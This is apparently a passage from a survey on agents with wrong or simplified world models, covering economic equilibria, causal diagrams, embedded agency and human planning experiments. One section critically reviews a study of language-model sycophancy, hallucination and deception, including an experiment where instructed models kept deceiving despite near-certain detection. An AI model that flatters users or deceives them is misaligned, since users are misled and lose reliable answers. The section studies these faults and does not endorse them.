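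$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\ln\frac{T(s,a,s')}{T_\theta(s,a,s')}$$

where T gives the true transition probabilities and T_θ the candidate's. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, averaged over the situations in which the agent actually finds itself.

The seller who charges 3 meets all three conditions. Charging 3 is optimal if the chances of a sale are 50% and 65%, those chances fit her data best, and her data come from charging 3. Her model still predicts badly, with a divergence of 0.19 a day, but no other candidate would predict better.

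This formula gives no weight to actions the agent never takes, so the agent can believe anything about them that its candidates allow. Charging 2 forever is therefore also an equilibrium if the seller is convinced that nobody would pay 3 and so never tries it. A few trials would correct that error, which is like the short-sighted agent's in the chocolate problem, but the seller who stays at 3 has made those trials and is misled by the results.

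Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the candidates meet some technical conditions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that there may be none with infinitely many states, using examples of processes that never settle into stable long-run frequencies. Esponda and Pouzo also proved that if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium, provided that the agent is impatient enough or expects to learn nothing more. They did not prove that behaviour must settle down.

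Sometimes no single action is stable. In an example from the 2014 paper, a seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units, earning 68, or charge 10 and sell 2 units, earning 20. She models demand as a straight line in which each increase of 1 in the price loses at most 3.5 sales, but the true figure is 4. If she always charges 2, a line that exactly fits her data predicts 10 sales at the higher price, which would earn 100, so charging 10 looks better. If she always charges 10, every line that fits her data makes charging 2 look better. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 one time in 36, and each time earns 48 less than she would have by charging 2.

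#### Pessimism that feeds itself

The same authors describe a worker who doesn't realize that people tend to lose their jobs when new ones are scarce. Suppose good and bad months are equally common and follow no pattern. In a good month, 5% of workers lose their jobs and 80% of unemployed workers get an offer. In a bad month, both figures are 20%. The average chance of an offer is therefore 50%, but the worker learns whether offers arrive only when she is out of work, and the month in which she loses a job is usually a bad one.

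If she accepts every offer, she comes to believe that the chance of getting one is 42%. If she turned down half of them, she would spend more of her time looking for work in ordinary months, and her estimate would rise to 46%. Her pessimism leads her to accept worse jobs, which keeps her estimate low.

#### Wrong models that do no harm

A stable error in the model needn't lead to a bad decision. Esponda and Pouzo consider people who don't understand that their tax rate rises with their income. Suppose that earning x thousand dollars incurs a tax of x²/200 thousand dollars and takes effort equivalent to losing the same amount again. The best income is $50,000, which leaves $25,000 after tax and effort.

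A taxpayer who thinks the tax is a fixed share of income confuses her average rate with the rate on her next dollar. She ends up earning about $67,000 and is left with about $22,000. At that income, she thinks she would pay a third of any extra income in tax, but she would really pay two thirds. Another taxpayer thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of income. This model is also wrong, but he learns the correct rate on his next dollar from small changes in his income from year to year, so he earns exactly $50,000. Like the value-equivalent models discussed earlier, his model is right about the one thing his decision depends on.

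### A missing link in a causal diagram

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, studies agents who have plenty of data but misunderstand what causes what. Each agent has a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The agent learns from the data how probable each value of a variable is given its supposed causes, then multiplies these probabilities to form an overall belief. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this framework is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium.

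Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, calls one of his examples the Dieter's Dilemma. It concerns a person who can take a dietary supplement. In a version with simple numbers, half of all people are healthy, and the supplement has no effect on this. A chemical in the blood reaches an abnormal level only in unhealthy people who don't take the supplement. The dieter thinks that the supplement affects the chemical and that the chemical affects health. Her diagram is therefore a chain, supplement → chemical → health, and she predicts her health with

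$$P(\text{healthy}\mid a)=\sum_c p(c\mid a)\,p(\text{healthy}\mid c)$$

where a is whether she takes the supplement and c is the level of the chemical.

Suppose half of the people in her data took the supplement. Everybody who took it has a normal level of the chemical, and so do half of the others. Two thirds of the people with a normal level are healthy, and none of those with an abnormal level are. The dieter therefore expects a two-thirds chance of being healthy if she takes the supplement and a one-third chance if she doesn't. The real chance is one half in both cases.

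Her diagram lacks a direct link from the supplement to health. With that link, she would estimate the chance of health separately for each combination of supplement and chemical, and together those estimates would put the chance of health at one half whether or not she took the supplement. Without the link, she assumes that a normal level of the chemical means the same in everyone, although it is a sign of good health only in people who don't take the supplement.

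The size of her error depends on how many other people take the supplement. If hardly anyone does, a normal level is an excellent sign of health, and she expects the supplement to raise her chance of being healthy from 50% to nearly 100%. If nearly everyone does, she expects a rise from 25% to 50%. If the unpleasantness of taking it equals a third of the value of being healthy, half of people take it in equilibrium. At that point, everyone expects the benefit to just offset the unpleasantness, although the supplement doesn't improve anyone's health.

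The dieter's forecast is still correct on average. Half of the people expect a two-thirds chance of health and half expect one third, which averages to the true one half. Spiegler (2016) proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* that forecasts are never biased on average if and only if the diagram is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable have a direct link between them. A simple chain meets this condition, so an agent that checked only whether its forecasts were right on average would find nothing wrong with the dieter's model.

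The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes research on the limits of such an illusion. If two normally distributed variables are unrelated, a model that links them in a chain through a third variable can suggest a correlation of at most 0.5 between them. The correlation it implies is the product of the correlations along the two links, and when the ends are unrelated, the squares of those two correlations can't add up to more than 1.

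### Agents smaller than their world

The seller and the dieter could each have found the truth with one more variable or link in their models. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that real agents can never model everything, because an agent is part of the world it is trying to model.

Their argument concerns the usual guarantee for Bayesian learning, which holds only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of one in a million, its predictions will never fall behind those of the true environment by more than about 14 in total, measured in logarithms of probability. This limit applies however long the agent lives, so its errors must eventually become rare. The seller who charges 3 falls behind by 0.19 a day on average, so she passes 14 in about ten weeks and continues to fall further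 behind.

An agent can't store a description of every detail of the world, because the description would have to include the agent's own memory, which contains the description. The agent might be able to store a few short laws that generate the world, but working out what they imply, including its own next decision, would take far more computation than it has. Even unlimited computation wouldn't remove the problem entirely. An idealized agent called AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

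A Bayesian agent still has a weaker guarantee, that it will predict nearly as well as the best of its candidate models. This doesn't help the seller, because her predictions are already as good as her candidate models allow.

However, the argument doesn't show that any particular error will last or do much harm. It only removes a general reason to trust that experience will correct the agent's errors. Even when the world is too large to describe, the agent may be able to describe the part that matters for its decision well enough, as the taxpayer with the straight line did.

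#### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed the theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to restore some guarantees. An ordinary hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, so it can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

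The seller could consider the hypothesis that a price of 2 sells at least 40% of the time and a price of 3 at least 20%, whatever else is going on. This hypothesis is true, although it doesn't mention the previous day. In the worst case, a price of 2 earns 0.8 a day and a price of 3 earns 0.6, so she charges 2. She earns 1.6, more than she would with her original model. She is partly lucky, since the hypothesis guaranteed only 0.8.

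If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, theorems of this kind can guarantee that the agent eventually does about as well as that set allows in the worst case. Small agents can meet this condition much more easily than the ordinary one, but they still have to meet it. A set wide enough to safely include the true environment may also guarantee very little. Kosoy proved bounds on the losses of such learners for a class of bandit problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), but the theory has not yet produced a practical planner for large environments.

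### When agents abandon a wrong model

An obvious objection to all these examples is that the agents ought to notice that their models are wrong. Suppose the seller charges 3 for a hundred days. Her model predicts that she will switch between making a sale and not making one on about half of the days, but in reality she will switch on only about a fifth. If her model were right, the chance of so few switches would be less than one in a hundred million. Bayes' rule can't use this evidence, because all her candidate models fail in the same way, but a person can look for a better model that isn't among them.

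Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein reply in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2018) that people pay attention only to what is relevant under their model. The seller has no reason to remember the order of her sales, so she may keep only a tally for each price. The tally shows a sale on half of her days at 3 and on 65% of her days at 2, as she expects. The dieter could find her mistake by comparing the health of people who do and don't take the supplement, but she thinks she only needs to look at the chemical.

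According to Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, errors can persist even when attention takes almost no effort and the mistake is serious. A person with poor self-control may never find out that they have it. The naive discounter, for example, plans every day to work tomorrow and never counts the earlier plans. People discover their errors when information they keep for another reason happens to reveal them. If the seller keeps a dated list of sales for her accountant, she may notice that the sales come in runs.

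Errors might also disappear through competition between models. In *Which Misperceptions Persist?* (2023), Fudenberg and Lanzani imagine a series of generations, each learning from data the previous one produced. Models that lead to better actions spread, and occasionally a few people adopt a different model. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that a wrong model can survive even against a rival that fits the data better, if the rival leads to worse actions.

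A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if the old model's errors cancelled out. Suppose a farmer's crop needs 100 litres of water but he thinks it needs 80, and his pump delivers 10 litres a minute but he thinks it delivers 8. He runs the pump for ten minutes, and the crop gets the 100 litres it needs. His daughter measures the pump and corrects only that error. Her model is more accurate, but she runs the pump for eight minutes and the crop gets only 80 litres. Selecting models by the decisions they produce removes errors that lead to worse actions than a rival model would, but it may leave other errors in place.

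Experience can correct a simplified model if the agent keeps the data that contradict the model and has an alternative to compare it with. But an agent that simplifies to save memory and computation is likely to store fewer of those data and consider fewer alternatives.

### An application to language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to large language models. They argue that several well-known faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), are the rational behaviour of agents with misspecified models. The evidence differs a great deal between the paper's proofs about very simple agents, its experiments with real language models, and its proposals for making AI systems safer.

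#### What the proofs cover

The sycophancy proof concerns an agent with two actions, agreeing with the user and correcting them. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The agent's model assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so it has only one number to learn, the chance θ that agreement wins approval. If the agent agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

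$$\theta^*=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and the agent prefers to agree if this is above one half.

Suppose agreeing with the user wins approval with probability p_S = 0.7 and correcting the user wins it with probability p_H = 0.9, so correcting is better. An agent that always agrees wins approval 70% of the time, infers that correcting would win it only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects infers that agreeing would win approval only 10% of the time and keeps correcting, so both behaviours are equilibria. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.4, the agent infers from either action that the other is better, so it keeps switching. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. If the agent could learn the two probabilities separately, p_H would only have to be greater than p_S.

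Another proof concerns deception. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, honesty earns 10, successful deception earns 100, and getting caught loses 100, so deception pays if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can't believe this chance is above 10% will deceive forever, even if it gets caught every time, and one that can't believe it is below 90% will never deceive. The proof is correct, but the result is close to the assumption, because these limits on belief already prevent any evidence from changing either agent's decision.

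#### What remains a conjecture

The proofs don't establish that language models have such limits. Xu and colleagues assume that a model trained on human ratings treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. They then relabel the two actions and make the same assumption about fluency and accuracy to get their result for hallucination, the confident assertion of falsehoods.

The experiments used six language models and involved no training. In the sycophancy experiment, each model chose 50 times in a row between agreeing with a false statement and correcting it, and its prompt included the results of its last ten choices. The models mostly corrected the user when only correction usually won approval, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. They varied more when both usually won approval, and switched most often when neither did.

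This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A learner that repeats an action after it wins approval and switches after a failure would also stick with either action when both usually succeed, and switch often when both usually fail. It wouldn't need to believe that the two probabilities add up to 1. To tell these explanations apart, one could ask the models to estimate the chance of approval for the action they hadn't been taking.

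In the deception experiment, the researchers set the limits on belief by giving the models instructions that made them overconfident, pessimistic or somewhere in between. The overconfident models kept deceiving even when they were almost certain to get caught, and the pessimistic ones hardly ever deceived even when there was no risk. This is good evidence that instructions can outweigh a short record of results, but not that training leaves language models with fixed limits on what they can believe.

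Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an AI system is able to believe instead of relying on rewards. They suggest building in a component that can never output a low risk of detection, choosing training data that emphasize failure and caution, and removing the parts of a network that represent optimistic beliefs. They tested none of these methods. A system that couldn't recognize a low risk would also have a misspecified model, and it would keep overestimating the risk wherever it was actually low.

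## Whether people simplify as the theory of limited computation predicts

If people simplify to save computation, they should leave out details that make little difference to their plans and keep the ones that matter. They should also simplify less when simplifying would reduce their rewards more. A fixed habit can produce the same behaviour wherever it works well, so experiments are most informative when the habit no longer works well.

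### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

In the maze experiments, Ho and colleagues tested their theory that people choose the few details that give the best plan. Participants saw a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. They moved a dot to a goal with the arrow keys and earned ten cents if they didn't take too long. Then they saw the maze again with one obstacle highlighted at a time, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of it they had been.

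The first experiment had 161 participants and twelve mazes, with 84 obstacles in total. The theory gives each obstacle a probability of being in the construal. When this probability was one standard deviation higher, awareness was higher by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one point out of eight. The increase was 0.115 when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, which forced them to plan the whole route first.

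But obstacles that matter usually lie close to the route, and people may remember them only because they are close. Ho and colleagues therefore made new mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected the plan, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. They also replaced the ratings with a memory test. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in it. People were better at remembering the distant obstacles that mattered than ones that didn't. Ho and colleagues then used a version of the theory in which people revise their construal as they plan, and fitted its noise parameters to the data. This version explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in how accurately people remembered them, but only 53% of the variation in awareness in the first experiment.

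Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same pictures for the same length of time while doing another task, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. After Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered, the theory still helped predict the planners' answers, but its coefficient fell from 0.104 to 0.039 for people's confidence in their memory and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness. So planning affects what people notice, but much of the pattern overlaps with what they notice when they only look at a maze or follow a path through it.

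Ho and colleagues also compared their theory, value-guided construal, with ten rival predictors. Six were distances or timings, such as how close an obstacle was to the goal or to the path taken. Two came from theories of how people represent places they are likely to pass through. The other two came from search algorithms that explore promising routes in a complete map, where noticing an obstacle is only a side effect of the search running into it. The researchers put all eleven predictors in one statistical model and tested how much removing each one worsened the fit. Removing value-guided construal had the largest or second-largest effect on all nine measures of awareness, memory and attention.

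These results are good evidence that people consider only some of the obstacles when they plan, and that an obstacle's relevance to the plan affects whether they consider it. They are weaker evidence that people choose the best subset. The experiments didn't vary how much people would lose by taking a bad route, so they can't show whether people consider more obstacles when a bad route would lose them more.

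### Obstacles near other obstacles

Some of what people notice has little to do with the plan. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) asked whether people also notice an obstacle just because it is near another one. They reanalysed two of the earlier maze experiments, with 161 and 162 participants, and ran a new one with 35. In the new experiment, participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and had six seconds to plan.

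In the first of these data sets, people who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29. The coefficients for the two farthest obstacles were −0.13. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how relevant each obstacle was to the plan, and it also appeared in the other two data sets.

People also seem to attend better when they can focus on one side of a maze. Their awareness of obstacles matched the predictions of value-guided construal more closely when most of the relevant obstacles were on the same side, left or right. In the new experiment, however, people attended on average to the wrong side in three of the twelve such mazes. Some participants consistently favoured one side across mazes, even when the relevant obstacles were evenly spread.

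To capture the effect of neighbours, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged each obstacle's predicted probability of being noticed with those of any obstacles within three squares. Suppose an irrelevant obstacle has a probability of 0.1 and two relevant neighbours have 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, its new probability is 0.6, so the model predicts that people will probably notice it. The same averaging lowers the probability for a relevant obstacle surrounded by irrelevant ones.

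This model fitted all three data sets better than the original, by between 71 and 203 points on the BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A difference of 10 points usually counts as strong evidence. In the new experiment, the whole improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. In the other mazes, the original theory fitted better by 42 points.

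The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' criticisms with the paper. One reviewer objected that the study relied on people's own reports of their awareness and did not show that noticing irrelevant obstacles made anyone's route worse. Another found it psychologically implausible that people would first form the optimal construal and then let attention distort it, and asked for a better reason to make the spotlight three squares wide.

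Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that, in the earlier experiments, the obstacles people reported noticing were largely the ones other participants remembered correctly (a rank correlation of 0.86). They set the width at three squares because that was the typical distance to an obstacle's second-nearest neighbour. Using a separate width for each person improved the fit further, though they had few trials per person.

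In a new analysis of performance, the final version of *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that, surprisingly, people were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the optimal construal. The researchers suggest that people solve one-sided mazes quickly because of how attention works, which the theory doesn't take into account. But participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with few wasted moves, so noticing the wrong obstacles did them little harm. In an easy maze, habits of attention that look suboptimal under the theory may barely affect performance. Testing whether these habits are real errors would require mazes in which overlooking a relevant obstacle leads to a long detour.

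### Adding details while planning

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for people to find a good construal without comparing every subset of obstacles. A planner starts with a nearly empty map, imagines a route to the goal and follows it mentally. If the next step would run into an obstacle that isn't in the map, the planner adds it and finds a new route from there. Obstacles that haven't been needed for a while may drop out of memory.

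The two theories make different predictions about what people notice. Suppose two routes look equally short and an obstacle blocks the left one. Value-guided construal predicts that everyone will include the obstacle in their simplified model, because a planner who left it out might choose the blocked route. The just-in-time theory predicts that only people who happen to think of the left route first will notice it.

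Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data with both theories. The theories' predictions about memory were almost the same, and their correlations with people's answers were 0.95 for just-in-time planning and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The gap was larger in two experiments that hid the obstacles until the participant moved the mouse over them, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 for just-in-time planning and 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. This comparison may be slightly unfair to value-guided construal, which uses the locations of all the obstacles to choose among them, whereas these participants had to uncover an obstacle before they could judge whether it mattered.

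In a better test, people saw a ball above an array of bumpers, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then had to remember where a bumper had been. Some bumpers were certain to be hit but made no difference to which bucket the ball fell into, while others made a large difference but would be hit only about half the time. Value-guided construal implies that people should remember the second kind better, but they remembered the first kind better. With parameters carried over from an earlier experiment, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

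So people's models include things that don't affect the outcome and sometimes omit things that do. But someone predicting where a ball will fall has no actions to choose, so they aren't planning. The result is therefore stronger evidence against value-guided construal as a general theory of what people represent than as a theory of planning.

It also doesn't show that people waste effort. Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored several procedures on the length of the route they found, with penalties for computation and for each obstacle represented. Just-in-time planning scored best under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal scored best only when computation carried no penalty and remembering obstacles carried a low one. Bounded optimality counts the work of finding a model, so by that standard it may be sensible to remember a few useless bumpers.

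People can also save effort by observing everything in less detail. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people tried to learn how changing a flask's properties affected the outcome, and chose at each step whether to observe in coarse, medium or fine detail. Medium detail was enough for the task. People chose it on 43% of decisions and moved towards it as they went on, which suggests they were learning how much detail they needed. But they chose fine detail, which was more than the task required, on 38% of decisions and coarse detail on only 19%, so they weren't minimizing effort.

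### Stopping at a large loss

Besides leaving obstacles out of their model, people may stop considering some sequences of actions. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people prune a sequence, meaning they stop considering it, as soon as they meet a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. Their 46 volunteers moved between six places on a screen. Two buttons led from each place to two others, and every move brought a gain or a loss. Participants had two to eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out.

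The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third, while the largest gain was always 140. In one three-move problem, the route through the large loss also included the gain of 140 and a loss of 20, so overall it lost 20 in the first group but gained 20 in the second and 50 in the third. The best route that avoided the large loss lost 20 in every group. Pruning therefore did no harm in the first group and cost the most money in the third.

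Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to people's choices. A model in which people plan all the way to the end predicted 77% of choices, meaning that it gave the higher value to the option people chose. Adding a constant chance that planning stops at each step improved the fit, and allowing a separate chance of stopping after a large loss improved it again. The best model also included an attraction to places that had given high rewards in the past, and it predicted 91% of choices. In this model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than elsewhere.

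Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, could produce much the same choices as pruning. A person who stops at a loss of 100 and never considers the gain of 140 behind it values the branch at −100, and so does a person who considers both but weighs the loss as if it were 240. Huys and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they had many sequences, and what comes after the loss doesn't affect a person who stops there. People did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the models still needed pruning to explain their choices.

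If people pruned only where it saved more effort than it lost in reward, the group with losses of 70 should have pruned least. But allowing different parameters for each group didn't improve the model, and the participants who lost most by pruning seemed to prune as much as the others. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, like an animal freezing at a sign of danger. They also found that people with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, although all were healthy volunteers and the predicted link with neuroticism didn't appear.

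Each group had only about 15 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in pruning. Pruning by reflex may also be a good strategy over a whole life. If plans that begin with a disaster seldom turn out well, people who don't think them through will save a lot of effort and rarely miss a good plan. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people work out the best simplification for each new task, but it leaves open whether evolution or experience has given them one that works well on average.

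Another result fits both views. Participants in the group with losses of 70 would take the large loss when it came at the start of a three-move problem, but often avoided it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. They might have pruned more because the longer problem was harder, but Huys and colleagues show that a fixed chance of stopping at each step can produce the same pattern, because its effects build up with depth.

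### Where people look and how far ahead

Thinking is hard to observe, so researchers have devised a task in which clicks stand in for steps of thought. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a version in which each location on a map hides a gain or a loss. Before setting off, participants can click on locations to reveal their values, for a fee per click, so the experimenter knows exactly what each click costs.

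*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* calculates the best way to think by treating thinking as a decision problem of its own, in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations.

Suppose two routes each have a near stop worth +1 or −1 and a far stop worth +10 or −10, with even odds, and each click reveals one stop and costs 1. Revealing one far stop raises the expected result by 5, because the traveller can take that route if the stop shows +10 and the other route if it doesn't. Revealing a near stop raises the expected result by only 0.5, which is less than the fee. The best strategy is therefore to click on one far stop and then choose a route. On a second map, where the near stops have the larger amounts, it is better to click on a near stop. Somebody who always planned forwards from the start would do well on this second map but would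 waste money on the first.

Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, used this approach to test whether people adapt their planning to the environment. They found that familiar search rules, such as always following up the most promising route so far, are close to optimal in some environments and poor in others. People changed their strategies with the environment, and the optimal model described them better overall than any single rule did. This experiment distinguishes saving effort from following a fixed habit much better than the maze experiments do, because a person with one habit would have clicked the same way everywhere. The researchers also found systematic departures from the optimal strategy, which they attributed to limits that their model didn't include.

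People may be more economical in this task than in ordinary life, because they pay a visible fee for each click, whereas thinking normally has no fee. That could help reconcile these results with the pruning experiment, where people paid nothing to think and stopped considering a sequence of moves when they reached a large loss.

Practice also changes how people plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model to each player's moves that searches the most promising lines first, prunes the rest and sometimes overlooks features of the board. In laboratory games and a large set of games from a mobile app, better players planned more steps ahead and remembered positions more accurately.

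This rules out a planning depth that is the same for everybody and never changes, but it doesn't explain why depth increases. Practice may make each step of search easier, so that more steps are worth taking, or players may simply acquire a habit of looking further ahead. To distinguish these explanations, one could change the stakes of a game without changing the player's skill, and see whether planning depth changes with them.

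There is similar uncertainty about a study of how people behave in bandit problems. In *Forgetful Bayes and Myopic Planning*, Zhang and Yu (2013) analysed data from 451 people who each played 20 games, with four options and 15 trials per game. They compared an optimal learner and planner with several simpler models, including one that stays with an option after a win and switches after a loss.

The model that best described people's choices combined two simplifications, one of them in learning. In this model, players learn as if an option's chance of paying out could change between trials, although it actually stayed the same throughout each game. If a player assumes a 20% chance of a change at every trial, a result from five trials ago has only a 33% chance of still being relevant, so the player gives it less weight.

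The other simplification was in planning. The model is an update-myopic agent with a cutoff of 1, which plans as if it will learn only from its next choice. Zhang and Yu found that this combination earned rewards closer to the optimum than the other simple models did.

That looks like a good use of limited computation, but bandit problems suit update-myopic agents, and people may use the same strategy where it works badly. The restaurant example, in which the agent has to walk to the information, would be a better test of whether people extend their planning when they need to. Forgetting could reflect a limited memory, or a belief that things change, which is sensible in most of life. The data fit both explanations, but the difference matters to an observer because someone with the belief might give it up on learning that the payoffs were fixed.

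### Errors that save nothing

An agent with limited computation should err by adjusting its beliefs too little, rather than in the wrong direction. Suppose someone gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, then hears evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance should fall to about 54%. A person who saves effort might stop at 65%, or ignore the evidence and stay at 70%. Raising the estimate to 80% would take more effort than ignoring the evidence and would be less accurate.

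In *Can resources save rationality?*, a reply to Lieder and Griffiths's paper on resource-rational analysis, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2020) argue that people do make errors in this wrong direction. One of their two examples is belief polarization, in which people who hear evidence against their view come to hold it more strongly. The other is the size–weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. People expect the larger object to weigh more, so combining that expectation with what they feel should make the larger one seem heavier.

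Neither example is as clear as it first appears. People can reasonably believe a claim more strongly after hearing evidence against it if they think the source is unreliable or biased. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) gave more than 10,000 people corrections of political claims on 52 issues and found no issue on which the correction strengthened the false belief. Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) proposed a Bayesian explanation of the size–weight illusion in which the mind compares hypotheses about how dense the two objects are. Their explanation fits the illusion, but they developed it to explain a known effect, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Both examples also concern beliefs and perception, so they provide little direct evidence about which details people use in a plan.

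The pruning experiment contains a planning error that is harder to explain as a way to save computation. From one of the six places, people could move to a second place at a loss of 20 and then make a large gain on the next move. They correctly did this about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. But Huys and colleagues found that people still moved there on about 40% of trials when they had only one move left, although the other button would have gained them 20. They seem to have been drawn to a place that had usually led to a reward. Remembering that a place is good takes little computation, but so does comparing the two possible outcomes of the last move, and the screen displayed symbols for both.

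## The case for modelling an agent's mistakes as random noise

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people want from their actions. Because people make mistakes, this requires an assumption about what those mistakes look like. The usual assumption is that the agent knows how its environment works and plans perfectly, but sometimes picks the wrong action by chance. This assumption has more in its favour than it may seem, even though it leaves out every simplification that people and other bounded agents use.

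### The standard model

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plans well from then on. The observer assumes softmax choice based on these values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q(s,b)}}$$

Suppose one option is worth 5 and another is worth 3. The agent picks the better one 55% of the time if α is 0.1, 88% of the time if α is 1, and 99.8% of the time if α is 3. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two values, so they would be the same for options worth 105 and 103.

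The observer uses the formula in reverse. If someone picks the first option 88 times out of 100, α times the difference in value must be about 2. The difference could be 2 with an α of 1, or 20 with an α of 0.1, so the observer needs other information, such as a known price, to set the scale.

### Two derivations

The formula may look like a convenient guess, but it follows from a theory of limited computation. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with an agent that has a default policy p₀, which it follows if it doesn't think at all. They assume that the cost of any change in the agent's information depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive changes add up, and that less probable changes cost more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The agent therefore chooses the probabilities p that maximize

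$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is expected utility and the second measures how far the agent has moved from its default. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, which gives

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}$$

If the default gives every action the same probability, this is softmax choice. In the example with options worth 5 and 3 and an α of 1, the softmax agent does better than one that always picks the better option, once the cost of leaving the default is subtracted:

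| Policy | Expected utility | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Always pick the better option | 5.00 | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| Softmax (better option 88% of the time) | 4.76 | 0.33 | 4.43 |

So a softmax agent is boundedly rational in a precise sense. But in this derivation the agent incurs a penalty only for changing what it does, not for working out what each action is worth. In a sequential problem, the agent would have to solve the whole planning problem to find Q before deciding how carefully to act on it. The derivation can justify some randomness in the final choice, but gives no reason to think people plan in a complete model.

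Economists usually derive the formula differently, with an agent that makes no mistakes. They assume that each action has some extra benefit or cost that the agent can see but the observer can't. If these extra terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the softmax formula gives exactly the probability that an action has the highest total value.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent with such hidden terms behaves exactly like one that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, the version common in machine learning. An observer could not tell the two apart from any record of states and actions, however long. This helps an observer who only wants to predict behaviour, because they don't have to know where the randomness comes from. The source matters more to someone who wants to give advice, since only an agent that makes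 mistakes would benefit from advice.

In both versions, the agent takes its own future randomness into account when it plans. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a "soft" maximum:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \sum_a e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

This is always at least as large as the best Q. If α is 1, for example, a choice between two options worth 5 each is worth 5.69, because the agent expects to take whichever turns out to have the better hidden term.

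### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The method's best-known application is similar to the workshop owner's problem. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust used monthly records for 104 buses, taken from about ten years of data.

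Mileage at engine replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000 across the fleet. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine of the same type at the same mileage. Rust attributed the rest of the variation to things that Zurcher knew but that were missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a lack of free service bays.

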